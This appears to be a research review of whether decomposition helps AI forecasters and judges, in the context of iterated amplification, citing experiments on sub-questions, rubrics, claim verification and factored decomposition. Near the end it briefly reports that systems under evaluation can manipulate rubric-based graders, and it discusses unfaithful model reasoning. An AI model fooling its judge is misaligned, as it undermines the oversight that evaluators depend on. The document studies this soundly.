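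The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues write that sub-answers "just need to help at all", because X can still learn from a team that does only 10% better. They concede that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

Forecasting can test a version of this assumption. If a model forecasts better after seeing answers to sub-questions than it does without them, the assumption holds for that kind of question, at least for one round of decomposition.

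### Which forecasting systems resemble it

| Design | Who answers what | How the answers become a forecast | Resemblance to amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's sub-questions | GPT-5 answers sub-questions without knowing the main one | Gemini 3 Pro weighs them | Closest |
| Agent of Hsieh and colleagues | Copies of GPT-4o carry out research tasks | The planning copy weighs the findings | Partial: the copies mainly gather facts |
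| ArbitrageForecaster | GPT-4o mini answers related questions separately | A formula makes the answers consistent | Partial: no judgment in the last step |
| Related questions of Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 answers opposites, alternatives and other thresholds | A small model trained on outcomes weighs them | Partial: the parts nearly repeat the whole |
| AuditForecast | One agent estimates every part | A formula multiplies the odds | A split without delegation |
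| AIA Forecaster | Ten agents answer the whole question | The system takes a mean or uses a supervisor | Averaging |
| System of Halawi and colleagues | No model has to answer the sub-questions | The system averages whole forecasts | Search and averaging |

Neither averaging nor search is amplification. When forecasts are averaged, every copy of the model attempts the whole question. Search adds material from outside instead of using the model's own answers to smaller questions. AuditForecast, the system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, splits the forecast, but the same agent sees all the parts and the main question.

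The experiment by Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch comes closest to testing the assumption. They told the agent writing the sub-questions that its colleagues could not ask it for clarification, and that the sub-questions should differ from one another and have uncertain answers. Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast both with and without the sub-answers, which is the comparison the assumption requires. The sub-answers improved the Brier score by 0.009, which could be due to chance. The experiment still differs from amplification, because a different model answered the sub-questions with new web research, and nobody trained a model on the result.

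ArbitrageForecaster better isolates the effect of dividing up the reasoning, because GPT-4o mini answered all the questions without new research. Making its answers consistent did not reliably improve accuracy. This result is discouraging but not decisive, because it comes from one small model and one rigid way of combining answers.

The FutureSearch experiment didn't control for computation, but this matters less for amplification than for forecasting. Amplification doesn't have to be efficient, so X could still learn from a gain that came from extra computation. But averaging repeated runs also uses extra computation to improve accuracy, and that gain soon runs out, as it did for the AIA Forecaster after about ten runs. A model trained to give that average directly would gain almost nothing from averaging again. Amplification needs improvements that continue from round to round, and no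 forecasting experiment has tested more than one round.

None of these researchers trained a model to imitate its own decomposed forecasts. Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on model-written forecasts, but they used the outcomes to select the good ones, which is impossible for a judgment with no outcome.

### Comparisons of decomposed and holistic judges

Researchers usually test AI judges against human labels or on texts whose quality the researchers control. The results depend heavily on what the judge breaks into parts.

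Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Incomplete answers counted as partly supported. A holistic prompt listed what to consider, including completeness. Another prompt had the judge list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference. A third had the judge list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered them.

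The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions. In ASQA, half of the candidates give only some of the answers in the reference. In TruthfulQA, half of the candidates are wrong, typically because they repeat a common misconception.

| Questions | Judge | Holistic | Splits the candidate | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
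| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

On ASQA, judges that split the candidate answer into claims often missed omissions, probably because their list contained only what the candidate had included. Splitting the reference answer instead largely fixed this, but used 28–29% more text than the holistic prompt. Splitting both did worse than splitting the reference alone. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they multiply probabilities along one chain of steps and overlook other routes to the event, because checking the listed steps does not reveal the missing routes.

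Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the benchmark's answers in half, so these labels reward a strict standard of completeness. Zhang also labelled 60 examples by hand and accepted some correct but incomplete answers as fully supported. One such answer gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. By the hand labels, splitting the candidate came first with all three judges and splitting the reference came last, though only one to four examples separated the methods. The best split therefore depends on whether the verdict is about truth or completeness.

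Whether each part has its own evidence also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim and supplying evidence matched to each part raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on one dataset. Splitting the claim but repeating the same evidence for every part made almost no difference on that dataset. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the benefit of splitting varied with the length of the text and the strength of the model checking it.

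Rubrics, or lists of criteria, are the most common form of decomposed judging. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts on feedback for school essays with expert preferences. The model judged the feedback either directly or against 166 yes-or-no items. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested judges that predict which of two pieces of code a person will prefer.

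| Task | Measure | Overall judgment | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay feedback | Agreement with experts | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| Legal work | Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Code, each answer scored alone on the rubric | Agreement with people | 60.4% | 47.5–50.3% |
| Code, answers compared on each criterion | Agreement with people | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The attorneys' rubric scores did much worse than their overall judgments, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with AI graders. Decomposition may not be the main cause, because the attorneys scored each document alone when they used the rubric but compared two documents when they gave an overall judgment. The results for code suggest that most of the loss comes from scoring each answer alone. Comparing two answers on each criterion did more than 11 points better than scoring them separately, though the methods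 for writing the rubrics also differed. It did only 1.4 points better than the overall judgment.

The correlation of 0.908 also makes the attorneys' individual judgments look better than they were. They preferred the document of higher intended quality 67% of the time, compared with 54% for preferences based on rubric scores. A modest advantage can produce a nearly perfect ranking when about 50 judgments are combined for each task.

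*Judge Anything* (2025) tested AI judges on text, images, sound and video. Rubrics and checklists generally improved agreement with people when the judge scored one output at a time, but they didn't help, and sometimes did harm, when it compared two outputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports a case where a judge comparing answers with a rubric did as well as one scoring each answer alone. These results are a reason not to treat the legal study as a test of decomposition by itself.

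The essay study shows the clearest gain from decomposition. Judgments made with the rubric matched the experts' on 125 of 136 pairs, while direct judgments matched on 107. If the pairs are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even if the two methods never failed on the same pair. But experts had helped to revise the rubric, and Jin and colleagues had tested it on 50 examples of good feedback, so some of the gain may come from that guidance about what matters in feedback rather than from decomposition.

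Poor guidance can make judges worse. *SoK* cites research in which agreement fell after a language model expanded rubrics written by people. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always help. It also found that the harmful items often overlapped with items people had written.

Another choice is whether to judge the criteria one at a time. The usual reason for doing so is to avoid the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two approaches using three inexpensive models and about 5,000 human labels from nine sets of texts. The models received either one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. Because they gave a verdict on every criterion in both cases, the test shows the effect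 of judging criteria separately, not the effect of having criteria at all.

Judging each criterion separately and judging with the whole rubric were equivalent within a margin of five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons. Seven more were inconclusive, and four showed significant differences, two in each direction. After correction for multiple tests, only two differences remained significant in the main analysis, and both favoured using the whole rubric. These were on essays by language learners, where using the whole rubric raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 14% to 20% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 30% to 36%. Judging each criterion separately cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

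Accuracy on those essays was low partly because the models marked too harshly. Luna's marks for individual criteria averaged 1.28 levels below the human labels. Each essay had six criteria, so adding up the marks would give a total nearly eight levels too low. Biased estimates cause the same problem in a long forecasting chain. Recalibration against human marks could correct much of the harshness.

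Using different models for different parts may not remove such errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a specialised classifier. When Jev was wrong but most confident, the language models made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Human labels are a weaker standard than event outcomes. Yang and colleagues point out that a rubric and an overall preference each define quality, so experts who label by one method may favour judges that use the same method. Pooling the labels of people who disagree can also make an AI judge appear to match or surpass humans, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026).

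A decomposed judge can be useful even if its total score is no more accurate. *Thomson* (2026) describes one for legal answers. Sorting its scores by jurisdiction and type of request revealed weaknesses in multi-step legal reasoning that a single score would hide.

### Hiding the main question from the copies

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, studied a different possible benefit of decomposition, more faithful reasoning. A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They tested one Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For example, to answer whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model could first ask when each band formed.

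Researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a fresh context without seeing the original question.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
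| Answers that changed after a mistake entered the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With decomposition, the model's answers depended more on its written reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning was more faithful. Factored decomposition was less accurate on ordinary questions but more accurate when a user suggested a wrong answer. After subtracting the accuracy each method lost to the suggestion, factored decomposition scored about 73%, compared with 65% for step-by-step reasoning and 57% for sub-questions in one text. Sub-questions in a single text made the model easier to mislead, so the protection seems to come from hiding the suggestion.

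FutureSearch's sub-forecasters were isolated in the same way. The experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues predate today's reasoning models, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

### Would the forecasting results carry over?

Many judgments that people might want from an AI contain forecasts. Choosing a transit system, for example, requires estimates of ridership, construction costs and delays, and a judge that combines these badly will probably choose badly. A judge can make some mistakes, such as counting the same evidence twice or treating related events as independent, whether or not anyone later learns the answer. Forecasting is a good place to look for these mistakes because forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

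But forecasters get feedback that other judges lack. Most questions in these experiments resolved within months, and developers can use the outcomes to recalibrate forecasts, choose prompts and train models. The same feedback improves holistic forecasts, so decomposition may have to beat a stronger alternative in forecasting than elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues note that with an external measure of quality, developers could let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best, without needing a person to propose how to split the question.

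The lack of feedback could make decomposition either more valuable or more dangerous. All of the measured gain in the FutureSearch experiment came from better calibration, which a formula fitted to past questions might also have provided. No such formula exists for judgments about the next thirty years, so sub-questions might be more useful there. But nobody would notice if the sub-questions introduced a bias, such as slight caution at each step, which makes the probability estimated from a long chain far too low. A model trained to imitate a judge with this bias would learn the error and could carry it into the next round.

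Judging also differs from forecasting because it can require value judgments that no outcome can settle, such as how much a faster commute is worth compared with years of construction. *SoK* describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed because the grading rules didn't cover the point in dispute. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. If copies of a model share such a preference, asking them more sub-questions is unlikely to recover the missing view.

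A system under evaluation may try to fool its judge, a problem forecasters do not have with future events. *SoK* cites research in which attempts to manipulate rubric-based graders through the graded text succeeded 57% of the time on average. Factored decomposition reduced the effect of a misleading suggestion because the copies of the model that answered the subquestions did not see it. A rubric judge usually has to read the suspect text to assess each criterion, so splitting the verdict into criteria does not provide the same protection.

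Sub-questions may also help forecasters mainly by leading them to new information. A judge that already has the whole memo can't benefit this way unless it checks something outside the memo to answer a sub-question, such as a cited case. The claim-checking results fit this explanation, since splitting claims helped when each part came with its own evidence.

Very long material could be an exception. Christiano and colleagues suggest splitting a question about a document too large for one person to read into smaller questions that each require only a small piece of the document. Hsieh and colleagues delegated research to copies of their agent for a similar reason.
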